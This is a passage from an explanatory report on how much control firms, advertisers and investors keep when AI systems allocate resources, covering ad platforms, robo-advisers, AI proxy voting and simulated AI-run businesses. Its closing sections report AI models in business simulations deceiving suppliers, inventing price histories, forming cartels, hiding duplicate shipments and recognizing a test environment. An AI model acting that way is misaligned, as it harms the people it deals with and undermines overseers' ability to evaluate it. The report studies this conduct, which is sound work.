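Small decisions can together pass the limit without any one of them looking dangerous. Suppose the grocery firm's AI may close any depot that loses money. Reopening a depot costs $1.5 million, and the directors can spend $3 million before their lenders object. They could reverse the first two closures. After the third, they would need $4.5 million to restore the old network, so the firm would have left those districts whether or not the directors wanted to. A spending limit on each decision would not prevent this, because closing a depot saves money. The directors could instead require the AI to keep a running total of what it would cost to undo its decisions, and to stop and ask when the total reached, say, $1.5 million. They would then answer one question after the first closure, with very little delay.

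High reversal costs alone don't show that people have lost control. A firm that builds a dam can't afford to move it, but its directors may have spent years choosing the site. So the test has to include whether the people in charge chose the direction while they could still afford a different one. The test also relies on cost estimates that may be too low, particularly if they come from the AI whose decisions are in question. Directors can check these estimates by occasionally reversing a decision to see what it costs. If reopening one depot or moving one program to another cloud provider costs three times the estimate, the firm is much closer to the limit than it appeared.

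## What do advertisers still decide when platforms ask only for a goal and a budget?

Online advertising is one of the few areas where very large numbers of firms already let AI allocate resources. A firm that advertises through Google or Meta can set a goal, such as more sales, and a budget. The platform's AI then chooses who sees the ad, where it appears and how much to bid for the space, and increasingly it makes the ad too.

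Google's version is Performance Max, a single campaign that covers Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and Google's other channels. According to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*, the advertiser supplies a budget, its business goals and the conversions it wants to measure, which are actions it values, such as a purchase or a shop visit. The advertiser can add text, pictures, videos, a product list and hints about likely customers. Google's AI sets the bids, chooses the audiences and divides the budget. It can also write headlines from the firm's website, generate videos, and send people to a different page of the site than the advertiser picked.

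### One campaign in numbers

Suppose the grocery firm wants more delivery orders and gives Performance Max $1,000 a day. The firm also sets a target return on ad spend, which is sales divided by advertising cost. A target of 500 per cent means the firm wants $5 of sales for every dollar it spends.

Google sells most advertising space by auction, often in the moment before a page loads. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* explains how the target becomes a bid. For each search, the AI predicts the value of a possible conversion from signals such as the person's device, location and the time of day, and it bids more where it expects a more valuable sale. A simplified version of the calculation is:

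highest bid per click = chance that the click leads to an order × value of the order ÷ target return

| Person | Chance of an order | Value of the order | Bid at a 500% target | Bid at a 400% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for same-day grocery delivery | 8% | $100 | $1.60 | $2.00 |
| Looks up recipes for a large party | 3% | $200 | $1.20 | $1.50 |
| Watches a cooking video | 1% | $60 | $0.12 | $0.15 |

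Google tries to meet the target on average, so its real bids can differ from those in the table. If a manager lowers the target from 500 to 400 per cent, every bid in the table rises by a quarter, and the firm wins more auctions at a lower return. The manager sets the target, and the AI, much like Ashby's thermostat, deals with the variety.

Google may spend up to twice the daily budget on a busy day, but it won't charge more than 30.4 times the daily budget in a month, which here is $30,400. If the campaign meets its target, it brings in $152,000 of sales. If the firm keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the food and delivery, it has $45,600 left, or $15,200 after paying for the advertising.

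At that margin, the firm needs a return of at least 333 per cent to break even, so the target it chooses determines whether the campaign makes money. Google recommends a target based on the campaign's return over the last few weeks. If the campaign has been returning 300 per cent, a manager who accepts a recommendation near that level sets a target that loses money. Performance Max also suggests up to three daily budgets, and Google tells advertisers that a higher one will make the campaign more effective. An advertiser that accepts both suggestions still has formal authority over the goal and the budget, but has mostly let Google, which sells the advertising, choose them.

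Google discourages finer control over bids. When an advertiser sets a target return, its own bid adjustments have no effect, except one that excludes a type of device. Google also advises against setting a maximum bid, because doing so restricts the AI, and offers that option only for certain Search and Shopping campaigns.

### What Zuckerberg wants and what Meta sells

In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described where he wants this to lead in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*. A business would tell Meta, "Here's the business outcome that I want, here's what I'm willing to pay", connect its bank account, and get as many of those outcomes as Meta could deliver. It would not need to produce an advertisement, know anything about its customers, or measure anything "except to be able to read the results that we spit out". He repeated the plan in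 Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, calling it a kind of "ultimate business results machine".

Under this plan, the business still chooses the outcome and decides what it is worth. Zuckerberg also said that firms could suggest their own material, and could limit the audience if they really wanted to, although Meta discourages limiting it.

By late 2026, Meta sells much of this as Advantage+. *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads* sets out the rules for developers. The advertiser chooses an objective, which can be sales, app installations or leads (contact details of possible customers). The campaign has Advantage+ status if Meta's system divides the budget, finds the audience and picks the placements, the spots on Facebook, Instagram and elsewhere where the advertisement can appear. If the advertiser takes back any of these decisions, the campaign loses the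 status. Even excluding a single placement from the campaign removes it, though excluding one across the firm's entire account does not.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Advantage+*, adds that the system treats the advertiser's audience settings as suggestions, and that in practice only location and a minimum age are firm limits. Suppose the grocery firm wants people over 70 to hear about its deliveries to the housebound. It can suggest that age group, but if parents in their thirties order more, the system may show them the advertisement instead. To restrict the advertisement to older people, the firm has to switch off the automatic audience.

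Meta is also trying to learn more about what each advertiser wants. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's business assistant will remember a firm's seasonal patterns, what the firm tried last quarter and the goals it has described. Meta is also testing a way for brands to upload their strategy. This may supply some of what the directors would have said at length and a one-line instruction leaves out, but it also means that the company selling the advertising interprets the strategy.

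Advertisers can use AI too. Meta (2026) lets other companies' AI agents connect to its advertising system to make changes, and one of those companies, Triple Whale, describes its agent as an "autonomous AI operator" for online shops. Another company's AI, rather than a person, may therefore choose a setting that Meta leaves to the advertiser.

In July 2026 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's business agents, which answer customers' messages, would soon suggest ways for a firm to grow. He said that over time Meta would like to offer a "business-in-a-box" that helps people start and run a whole business. These plans go beyond advertising and would extend Meta's role from execution and resource allocation into strategy.

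### Do advertisers who keep control do worse?

Spending through Meta's fully automated advertising tools passed an annual rate of $60 billion in October 2025, according to Meta (2025). Meta (2026) told investors that the rate was above $75 billion by the second quarter of 2026, and that its advertising revenue that quarter was $59.4 billion, equivalent to about $238 billion a year. If the figures are comparable, a little under a third of Meta's advertising revenue comes from campaigns that AI runs from end to end.

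The other two-thirds of the money comes from advertisers that keep at least one of these choices, so firms don't yet need full automation to survive. But many of these advertisers probably automate the remaining choices. The figures also measure money rather than firms, so they can't show how many advertisers have tried manual control and failed.

Most of the evidence on performance comes from Meta. When it launched its automated shopping campaigns in 2022, it reported 15 A/B tests, which split an audience at random and show each part a different campaign. Rijo reports that the automated campaigns had a 12 per cent lower cost per purchase than the advertisers' usual ones. For a shop that spends 10 per cent of its revenue on advertising and makes a 5 per cent profit, a 12 per cent saving would be worth 1.2 per cent of revenue and raise profit by almost a quarter. A rival that made this saving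 could use it to cut prices.

Meta also told investors about Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that had set up each campaign by hand. Purchases from the brand rose by 13 per cent after it adopted Advantage+. Meta chose this example, and was unlikely to choose a customer whose sales had fallen.

None of these results separates the effects of the choices that automated campaigns bundle together. Most of the gain could come from bidding, where people are weakest because nobody can set a new price for every search. If so, a firm might automate its bids, keep control of its audience and lose very little. A firm could test this by running an experiment in Google's ad system that compares new settings with its original campaign.

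As more firms automate their advertising, the pressure on those that hold out may also increase. When automation makes an advertisement more productive, advertisers can afford to bid more for the space. Meta's average price per advertisement rose 12 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which the company attributed to better-performing advertisements, the economy and exchange rates, among other reasons. Higher prices absorb some of the gain from automation, and firms that still run their campaigns manually pay those prices without getting any of the gain.

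### When the platform takes the choice away

A firm under competitive pressure can keep making a choice itself if it is willing to pay more. If automation cuts the cost per order by 12 per cent, the grocery firm could go on choosing its own audience by paying about 14 per cent more per order than its automated rivals (1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.14). But if the platform removes the setting, the firm loses that option regardless of what it is willing to pay or what its rivals do.

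In January 2025, Meta stopped advertisers from using detailed targeting to exclude people, for example by their interests. Rijo reports that Meta justified the change by citing 22 per cent better performance without the exclusions. Even if that figure is right for the average advertiser, some would have accepted worse results to keep certain people from seeing their advertisements. This loss of control is evidence of a dominant supplier's power, but it doesn't prove that competition between advertisers forces them to delegate.

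Meta announced in *ASC and AAC deprecation MAPI V25.0* (Patel, 2026) that it was retiring two older campaign types, one for shopping and one for apps. Both were automated, so removing them did not end manual advertising. Their replacement starts with everything automated, but Meta says its full range of tools remains available. Google also still offers ordinary Search and Shopping campaigns, although its *Set up Target ROAS bidding for Shopping campaigns* opens by suggesting Performance Max instead. If a search exactly matches a keyword in an advertiser's Search campaign, Google generally gives that campaign priority over the advertiser's Performance Max campaign.

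A setting that is still available can also restrict the platform less than it appears to. Social Media Today reports that Meta's system can still test alternatives to an advertiser's exclusions. This matters to a manager who excluded a placement because it might embarrass the brand.

Manual targeting had also become less effective because of a change by Apple that was unrelated to competition or Meta's preferences. In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people, and Meta lost most of the identifiers it had used to follow someone from an ad to a purchase. Rijo argues that making up for this loss took more data than any single advertiser had. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, advertisers then had less to gain from deciding for themselves.

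### Paying for sales that would have happened anyway

The advertiser chooses which conversions count and can give each a value. The platform decides which of those conversions to credit to its ads, then bids to get more like them. The goal can change at this step, because the advertiser wants sales it would not otherwise have made, while the system may pursue sales that the platform can credit to its ads.

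Suppose a regular customer of the grocery firm has a 50 per cent chance of ordering $100 of food on a given Friday, whether or not they see an advertisement. The formula above gives a bid of $10 for a click that changes nothing. For a stranger whose chance of placing the same order would rise from 1 to 3 per cent after a click, the formula gives a bid of only 60 cents, although the click would add $2 of sales on average. A system that bids according to who is likely to buy will therefore spend heavily on people who would have bought anyway. Google says that its method of assigning credit favours the contacts that add the most. This would reduce the problem if it works, but an advertiser can't confirm that it does from the campaign's own report.

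The best check is to withhold the advertisements from a random group. Suppose the firm randomly splits 200,000 people in half and advertises to only one half. That half places 2,500 orders and the other places 1,900, so the advertising caused about 600. If the platform claims credit for 1,000 orders, about 400 would have happened anyway, and a reported return of 500 per cent is really 300 per cent. Over a month, the grocery firm would believe it had made $15,200 when it had lost $3,040.

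The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis ran experiments of this kind at eBay, published in 2015 as *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. When eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name, almost all the visitors who would have clicked them arrived through free links instead. Other search advertisements did attract new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers whom the advertisements did not influence, so on average eBay lost money on these advertisements. Automation did not create this problem, since the experiments came before Performance Max and Advantage+ and people had chosen the keywords. But automation makes the problem harder to see when the same system picks the audience, places the bids and credits sales to its own advertisements.

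Small firms can rarely run such a test. If one half brings in 25 orders and the other 19, chance could easily explain the difference. These firms have to rely on the platform's figures, such as the average return of $4.13 per dollar spent on ads that Meta announced in June 2026. PPC Land (2026) points out that this average covers more than a million campaigns, some of which returned far less. Even if the ads caused all those sales, a shop that keeps less than 24 cents of each dollar of sales before ad costs would lose money at that rate.

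The problem is worse because platforms earn more when advertisers spend more. Google's AI bids for the advertiser in auctions that Google runs. Under Zuckerberg's plan to charge only for results, a business would not pay for advertisements that nobody acts on, but it would still pay for the Friday customer. Platforms have a reason for restraint, because a firm that finds it is losing money will leave. This incentive works best with large firms that can run their own tests.

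Meta used to give advertisers a simple way to cap the share of a campaign's budget that went to existing customers. The new Advantage+ setup has no such cap. Firms that know they need a limit can still create one. Meta's instructions for developers describe how to build one group of advertisements for existing customers, with its own spending limit, and another that excludes them.

Google's advertisers can correct the goal by changing the numbers. If tests show that only 60 per cent of the credited sales are extra, the grocery firm can raise its target to 556 per cent, equivalent to a true return of 333 per cent. It can also use value rules, which multiply the value of a conversion for certain customers or places. If the directors want more orders from a remote district, they can count each one double, and the bids there will roughly double too. People can therefore give the system a purpose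 other than this month's sales if they can put a monetary value on it and the platform's categories cover it.

The correction may not last. In August 2026, Google changed how its bidding works for campaigns that have a target and a limited budget, and warned that performance might swing temporarily. The system can bid differently even if an advertiser keeps its target at 556 per cent, so someone has to repeat the test.

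### Getting control back

Google has returned some decisions to advertisers. When it introduced Performance Max in 2021, advertisers could not themselves add negative keywords, which are words that stop an ad from appearing when someone searches for them. After years of complaints, Google made negative keywords generally available in 2025 and began to report results separately for each channel, so that advertisers could see how much of their money went to YouTube and how much to Search. Performance Max now has brand exclusions, which let a firm avoid paying for ads on searches for its own name, a practice eBay found wasteful. Google's *Performance Max*, a list of help topics, also covers excluding pages of a website and controlling the text that the AI writes.

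Meta has also loosened some of its restrictions. Jon Loomer's *Get Started with Advantage+ Shopping Campaigns*, a practitioner's guide, reports that these campaigns locked most settings at first and that Meta gradually allowed more changes. Advertisers still had almost no control over targeting or placements and could run only one group of advertisements per campaign. According to Loomer's *Advantage+ Campaign Creation*, the replacement dropped those restrictions. Meta was merging its automated and manual campaigns at the time, so it may not have been responding to complaints. Advertisers who use the extra freedom can lose their Advantage+ status.

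Performance Max lets firms exclude words while it continues to bid automatically, which shows that platforms can return some choices without giving up automation. But the platforms decided which controls to return, and a single grocery firm could not have forced them to. The firm can stop spending on its own, usually on the same day, which is far easier than reopening a depot. Its threat to stop is weaker if most of its customers find it through the same two companies, or if nobody on its staff remembers how to run a campaign by hand. A firm could preserve that skill by keeping a small manual campaign going, even at a higher cost per order, and comparing it with the automated one each quarter.

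## What do investors still decide when algorithms run the portfolio?

Investors handed over a goal and a sum of money long before advertisers did. A pension fund that hires an outside manager gives it an investment mandate, which sets out what the money should achieve, how much risk the manager may take and what it may not buy. The manager, or increasingly an algorithm, then chooses investments within those limits.

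Suppose the grocery firm's staff pension fund has $200 million. Its trustees might ask for a return of 3 per cent a year above inflation, with 50 to 70 per cent of the money in shares, at most 5 per cent in any one company, and nothing in tobacco. Thousands of portfolios would satisfy these terms, so the manager still makes nearly all the choices. But a computer can check the holdings against the limits every evening, and nobody can check in the same way whether a firm has followed an instruction to treat customers fairly. The trustees can also change course easily, because they can sell most listed shares within days. Investing should therefore be one of the easiest areas in which to delegate the work and keep the choice of goals.

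### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

A robo-adviser is an online service that does something similar for people with modest savings. It asks a few questions, turns the answers into a measure of how much risk the client should take, and buys a matching mix of funds. Services use different methods, but a textbook formula shows how the steps fit together:

share of the portfolio in stocks = expected extra return on stocks ÷ (risk aversion × volatility²)

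The extra return is how much more stocks should earn each year than a safe investment. Volatility measures how widely stock returns vary, and risk aversion is a number that is higher for more cautious clients.

Suppose a service asks about the client's age, income, savings and likely reaction to a market crash, and gives each answer 0 to 5 points. It sets risk aversion at 6 minus a fifth of the total. A client who would buy more stocks in a crash gets 5 points for that answer and a combined 10 for the other three. The total is 15, so their risk aversion is 3. If the service expects stocks to earn 6 percentage points more than bonds, with volatility of 20 per cent, it puts 0.06 ÷ (3 × 0.04), or half, of the client's money in stocks. The rest goes into bonds, which the formula treats as safe.

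| What changes | Risk aversion | Stocks | Bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| The client would sell everything in a crash | 4 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| The service expects an extra return of 4 points, not 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| The service expects volatility of 25%, not 20% | 3 | 32% | 68% |

Changing one answer moves an eighth of the client's money from stocks to bonds. If bonds return 3 per cent a year and stocks do as well as the service expects, $100,000 grows to about $574,000 over 30 years with the original answer and $464,000 with the new one. Few people know how they would react to a crash until they live through one, so most clients are guessing when they answer.

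The service's own assumptions matter even more. Either change in the last two rows moves more money than the most extreme change in the client's answer, and the client may never see those figures. The service also chooses the questions and the points and, like an advertising platform, may earn more from some choices than from others. The client has formal authority over the level of risk, but whoever wrote the formula has much of the real authority.

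### How much the top-level choice explains

A well-known 1986 study by Brinson, Hood and Beebower suggests that investors keep control of nearly everything that matters if they still choose the policy mix, the long-term division between stocks, bonds and other types of asset. The study compared the quarterly returns of 91 large US pension funds with those of each fund's policy mix. On average, the policy mix explained 93.6 per cent of the variation in a fund's returns over time.

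Ibbotson and Kaplan (2000), in *Does Asset Allocation Policy Explain 40, 90, or 100 Percent of Performance?*, pointed out that people often misread this figure. It measures how closely a fund's ups and downs follow its policy, not how far policy explains why one fund does better than another, or how much of a fund's return comes from its policy. They measured all three, using ten years of returns from 94 US mutual funds that held both stocks and bonds, and five years from 58 pension funds.

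| Question | Mutual funds | Pension funds |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a typical fund's ups and downs does its policy explain? | 88% | 91% |
| How much of the difference between funds' returns does policy explain? | 40% | 35% |
| How does the return on the policy alone compare with the fund's actual return, on average? | Slightly over 100% | 99% |

The high figures in the first row come mostly from simply being in the market. When Ibbotson and Kaplan compared every mutual fund with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, instead of with its own policy, the average share explained fell only from 81 to 75 per cent. Xiong, Ibbotson and colleagues (2010) cite several studies that make the same point. Trustees who pick a policy are therefore choosing much less than one might infer from the 93.6 per cent figure, since almost any policy that included plenty of stocks would have produced most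 of the ups and downs.

In the second row, other things, such as fees, timing and the choice of individual shares, account for about 60 per cent of the differences between funds. This proportion depends on how much freedom managers use. Ibbotson and Kaplan recalculated the mutual funds' results as if each had strayed only half as far from its policy, and policy then explained 81 per cent of the differences. When they assumed the funds had strayed one and a half times as far, it explained 14 per cent. The same would apply to an AI agent that chooses investments as well as placing trades. If its mandate has wide limits and it uses them, the client's policy will be a poor guide to whether the client ends up richer than other investors.

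The third row is the most encouraging for people who want to delegate. After costs, the managers' other decisions added nothing on average, so a client who kept the policy and left the rest to a cheap algorithm would typically have lost nothing. Ibbotson and Kaplan cite William Sharpe's explanation that all investors together are the market, so the average investor must earn the market's return minus costs. This remains true with AI, because investors can't all beat the market by adopting better agents, although one investor with a better agent can profit at the expense of the others.

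However, a policy mix is a form of resource allocation, not a goal. The pension funds in these studies had set their own mix, but a robo-adviser's client only answers questions, and the service sets the mix. Someone who keeps "a comfortable retirement" as a goal and delegates everything else has therefore given up the decision whose influence these studies measured.

### Defaults and index rules

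Many savers don't answer a questionnaire because their workplace pension plan puts them into a default fund unless they choose another. Whoever designed the default has often decided how much risk they take. Savers who know about the default and approve of it have lost nothing, but no one can tell from a saver's inaction whether they approve of it or have never thought about it.

Index funds pass another choice to a third party, the index provider, which writes the rules for which companies the fund holds and in what proportions. Suppose a provider excludes companies whose founders have extra votes. If funds worth $1 trillion track the index, and one such company makes up 0.4 per cent of it, those funds will sell $4 billion of its shares, though none of their investors asked them to. An investor who objects can move to a fund with different rules, but first has to find out that the rule exists.

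### Who votes the shares?

Shareholders can influence a company's purpose by voting, though they seldom use their votes to change it. When people invest through a fund, the fund's manager usually votes on their behalf. In 2022 and 2023, the three largest index fund managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, began letting more of their investors choose from a list of voting policies.

Proxy voting provides some evidence on how people treat defaults. *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Vanguard's programme, in which Vanguard keeps the vote unless an investor opts in. By the end of 2024, Vanguard had invited more than 1 million investors, and just over 40,000, or about 4 per cent, had taken part. Participation has since risen quickly, reaching 507,000 investors in July 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier, although Vanguard had also opened the programme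 to more funds (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*).

Many investors who take part leave the decision to company boards or to Vanguard. Measured by the money involved, 38 per cent of selections were for a policy of voting as each company's board recommends, and 28 per cent were for Vanguard's own policy. These investors may agree with the boards or with Vanguard. But in a survey for Vanguard, 85 per cent of investors said it was important for managers to consider their preferences, and managers will find that hard to do if investors never state them.

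Who makes the choice can change the outcome of a vote. Brav and colleagues estimated that 16 close votes would have gone the other way if the programme had covered all of Vanguard's index funds in 2024 and 2025. Some of these changes would have helped management and others its critics.

Fund managers also have reasons to delegate. Levine (2026), in *The AI Will Vote the Shares*, points out that someone with a diversified portfolio has to vote on hundreds of proposals a year, almost none of which matter to them financially. Brian Daly, an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, said in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, that managers came to believe they should vote every share. As a result, he said, they bought recommendations from a few firms called proxy advisers, which gained influence over companies without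 owning any of their shares.

Competition makes this worse, because a good vote gives a fund no advantage over its rivals. If careful research leads to a vote that adds 1 per cent to a company's value, every other fund holding the shares gains 1 per cent too, without paying for the research. Some scholars argue that large managers therefore have little incentive to oversee companies well, though Brav and colleagues note that others dispute this. Where the argument holds, managers will adopt AI because it makes voting cheaper, even if its votes are no better than people's.

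### What JPMorgan handed to AI

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm announced that it would stop using proxy advisers for US companies. Banking Dive reported that an in-house AI tool called Proxy IQ would "help make voting decisions" by analysing data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. According to The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, portfolio managers use the data to guide their votes.

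J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes using AI to assess companies' filings, collect data and summarise research. This is a smaller role than the idea of AI replacing proxy advisers might suggest. The firm's staff stopped seeing outside advisers' recommendations during the previous voting season. Since April 2026, the firm has also used no outside research on US companies, except in cases such as conflicts of interest, where it hands the vote to someone else.

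People still write the rules for voting shares. At J.P. Morgan Asset Management, committees that include senior investment, legal and risk staff approve the *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) every year. Some guidelines fix the vote in advance, though staff can override them. Others call for judgement, for example on executives' pay. In those cases a proxy administrator decides whether the firm's past experience settles the matter or the portfolio managers need to. Portfolio managers who disagree can vote their own clients' shares differently, and the firm split its vote on 2,198 proposals in 2025.

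Outside firms still process the votes, and they may decide how to vote shares that only the company's index-tracking portfolios hold. For some index strategies, they have full authority.

On important votes, the company's staff do far more than read a summary. Before the 2025 vote on a pay plan that could give Tesla's chief executive up to $1 trillion, they met Tesla four times, questioned most of its directors, and eventually voted in favour. But the staff voted on 100,672 proposals that year, led by 31 stewardship specialists. That is about 13 proposals per specialist every working day, although investment staff share the work. At that pace, they have to rely on summaries for most votes. If a summary makes an unusual proposal look routine, no portfolio manager will consider it.

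The company opposed management on about 10.5 per cent of proposals in 2025, so it did not automatically side with management. It cast those votes before it fully switched to its own research. Specialists could check the AI's summaries by reading the full filings for a random sample of meetings.

### Giving an AI voter a goal

An AI system can also recommend how to vote. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) asked a Llama model to recommend votes for or against shareholder proposals at US companies. When the model was given only the proposal and the arguments on each side, its recommendations matched those of ISS, the largest proxy adviser, 71.7 per cent of the time. Adding ISS's written voting guidelines raised this to only 75 per cent.

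The guidelines helped so little partly because a voting policy, like the contracts Grossman and Hart studied, leaves some cases unsettled. In the early years of the study, which covered 2009 to 2021, fewer than 15 per cent of ISS's guidelines on shareholder proposals called for a case-by-case decision. By 2021 nearly 45 per cent did, and the model matched ISS least often on these case-by-case proposals. ISS also sometimes seemed to break its own rules.

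An AI can settle those cases if its objective covers everything, but then the choice of objective matters a great deal. In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) trained models to maximise the value of the firm, which they measured by how its share price moved over the three days around a vote, relative to the movement expected from the wider market. For each proposal, the AI predicted this measure for passage and for failure, and recommended the outcome with the higher prediction. In close votes between 2020 and 2024, returns were about 1 percentage point higher when shareholders' decision matched the AI's recommendation. Shareholders' decisions matched it 53 per cent of the time, and ISS's recommendations matched it only 28 per cent of the time.

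These results show that AI can find profitable votes that people miss. But the AI was also more likely than shareholders and proxy advisers to oppose environmental and social proposals, which would suit an investor who cares only about returns. An investor who would accept a lower return for less pollution needs an AI with a different objective, and an AI can't learn from share prices how much return that investor would give up. Bakker and colleagues therefore present their AI as a way to measure what other goals cost, and don't say that shareholders should always follow it.

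*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes training an AI on each shareholder's preferences and having it vote for them. This would give small investors a say in votes they would never have time to study. But people who ignored Vanguard's invitation might also ignore the AI's questions about their preferences. The AI would then have to guess from other people's answers, and an investor who never checks the votes would never correct a wrong guess.

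Daly has encouraged fund managers to consider AI for voting. In remarks quoted by ESG Dive, he imagined an agent that would compare hundreds of proposals with a manager's "expressed values" at almost no cost. But according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026), he said that AI able to carry out its own recommendations should not replace human judgement. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, predicts that companies and activists will start to write their arguments for AI readers, which would give an advantage to whoever best understands how the models behave.

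### Votes that follow the board

Owners can give up their say without any AI. In December 2026, the SEC confirmed that investment managers and their clients may agree that the manager won't vote at all. Almazora reports that managers may also use mirror voting, which means splitting their votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders. Either method saves money, but neither brings the preferences of the fund's own investors into the vote.

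Another method lets individual shareholders sign up once to have their shares voted with the board at every meeting. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, reports that the SEC's staff approved such a plan for Exxon Mobil in 2025 and for Goldman Sachs and Tesla in September 2026, and said any company could copy Tesla's. Companies see these plans as a way to raise turnout, since individuals vote about 30 per cent of the time and institutions about 77 per cent. Companies don't have to offer a standing instruction to vote against the board.

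Goldman's 2025 vote on $80 million of bonuses for its two top executives shows how much automatic votes for the board could matter. About a quarter of the shares didn't vote, and roughly a third of the votes cast were against the bonuses. If all the missing shares had voted with the board, the opposition would have fallen from about a third of the vote to a quarter without anyone changing their mind. Not all of those shareholders would sign up, and at Goldman those who do can still change any vote or leave the plan. Otherwise, their shares will support whatever the board recommends, including on proposals not yet written.

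## How well do AI systems do when they set a business's strategy?

Leaving strategy to people can put a firm at a competitive disadvantage only if AI would choose a better strategy. Kulveit and colleagues expect that it eventually will, and Bakker and colleagues built an AI proxy adviser that found profitable votes shareholders had missed. But choosing what a business should sell, and to whom, is much harder than choosing how to vote, because a vote has two options and the share price reacts within days.

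### Early tests

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, compared business plans by entrepreneurs with plans by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They used five accepted and five rejected applications to a European startup accelerator. GPT-3.5 read each entrepreneur's description of a problem and wrote the rest of the plan, including the product, the market and how to reach customers. Then 250 people with investment experience each scored one version of every plan without knowing who had written it.

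GPT-3.5's versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, a small difference, and evaluators recommended them for acceptance about 5 percentage points more often. The AI versions clearly beat the plans the accelerator had rejected, but only matched the ones it had accepted.

Csaszar and colleagues also used an AI to score 138 plans from a startup competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with the human judges' average scores. The AI and the judges agreed most about finances (0.57) and least about innovation (0.21).

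Both studies measured what investors like, which is only a rough guide to what makes money. Nobody launched the AI's versions of the businesses. The entrepreneurs had also made one of the most important decisions, which problem to solve, before the AI started.

Another 2024 experiment, led by researchers at the University of Cambridge, tested strategy over several rounds. Mudassir, Munir and colleagues described it in *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*. Students, bank executives and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, ran a simulated car company. The researchers set the goal of raising the company's market value without being fired by a simulated board. GPT-4o beat most of the human players on most measures, but the board dismissed it sooner than the best students because it had pursued growth so hard that it coped badly when the market collapsed. Whether it was the better chief executive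 depends on how much the owners value growth compared with survival.

In a test from late 2025, people did several times better than the leading language models at running a simulated amusement park, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026). Skyfall AI, a startup that wants to automate whole companies, built the simulator. The company is developing an alternative to relying on language models alone, so it had a reason to look for their weaknesses. Newer models may also do better.

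### A simulated vending machine

The longest series of comparable results comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests whether AI can run businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced a simulation in which a model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some, for example by losing track of its orders or misreading the delivery schedule. One model tried to contact the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*). In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

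In the current version, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Andon set that goal, and no person approves the model's decisions during the year. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) give these averages over several runs:

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
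| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |

Even the lowest of these results is far better than the run in which the model called the FBI. But small gaps in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, while Andon gives its average a margin of $2,094 either way. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, so newer models don't always earn more.

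In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, finished only twelfth in a test of running a vending machine business for a year. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognized the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a trap. It also bargained weakly and missed wholesale prices by placing only small orders. Its low score may reflect its suspicion more than its ability to run a business.

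Several models made money dishonestly. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* (Miranda, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 formed cartels, lied to suppliers and betrayed other AI systems. Andon Labs found no collusion among the three models it tested in September, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In a real business, some of this would lead to lawsuits and lost suppliers, so a high balance in the simulation may overstate how good the strategy is.

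### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Andon Labs ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic described the experiment, Project Vend, in two reports in 2025. The companies told a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius to make a profit, and they could change its instructions or shut it down at any time. Claudius chose the products and prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the shelves.

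In the first phase, Claudius turned down an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. It bought metal cubes at customers' request and sold them at a loss, and it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. In about a month, the shop's net worth fell from around $1,000 to less than $800.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking costs, and added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to set its sales targets. Weekly losses became rare. But Seymour Cash contributed little to this improvement, because it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more. This fits the earlier concern that a second AI adviser may share the first one's blind spots.

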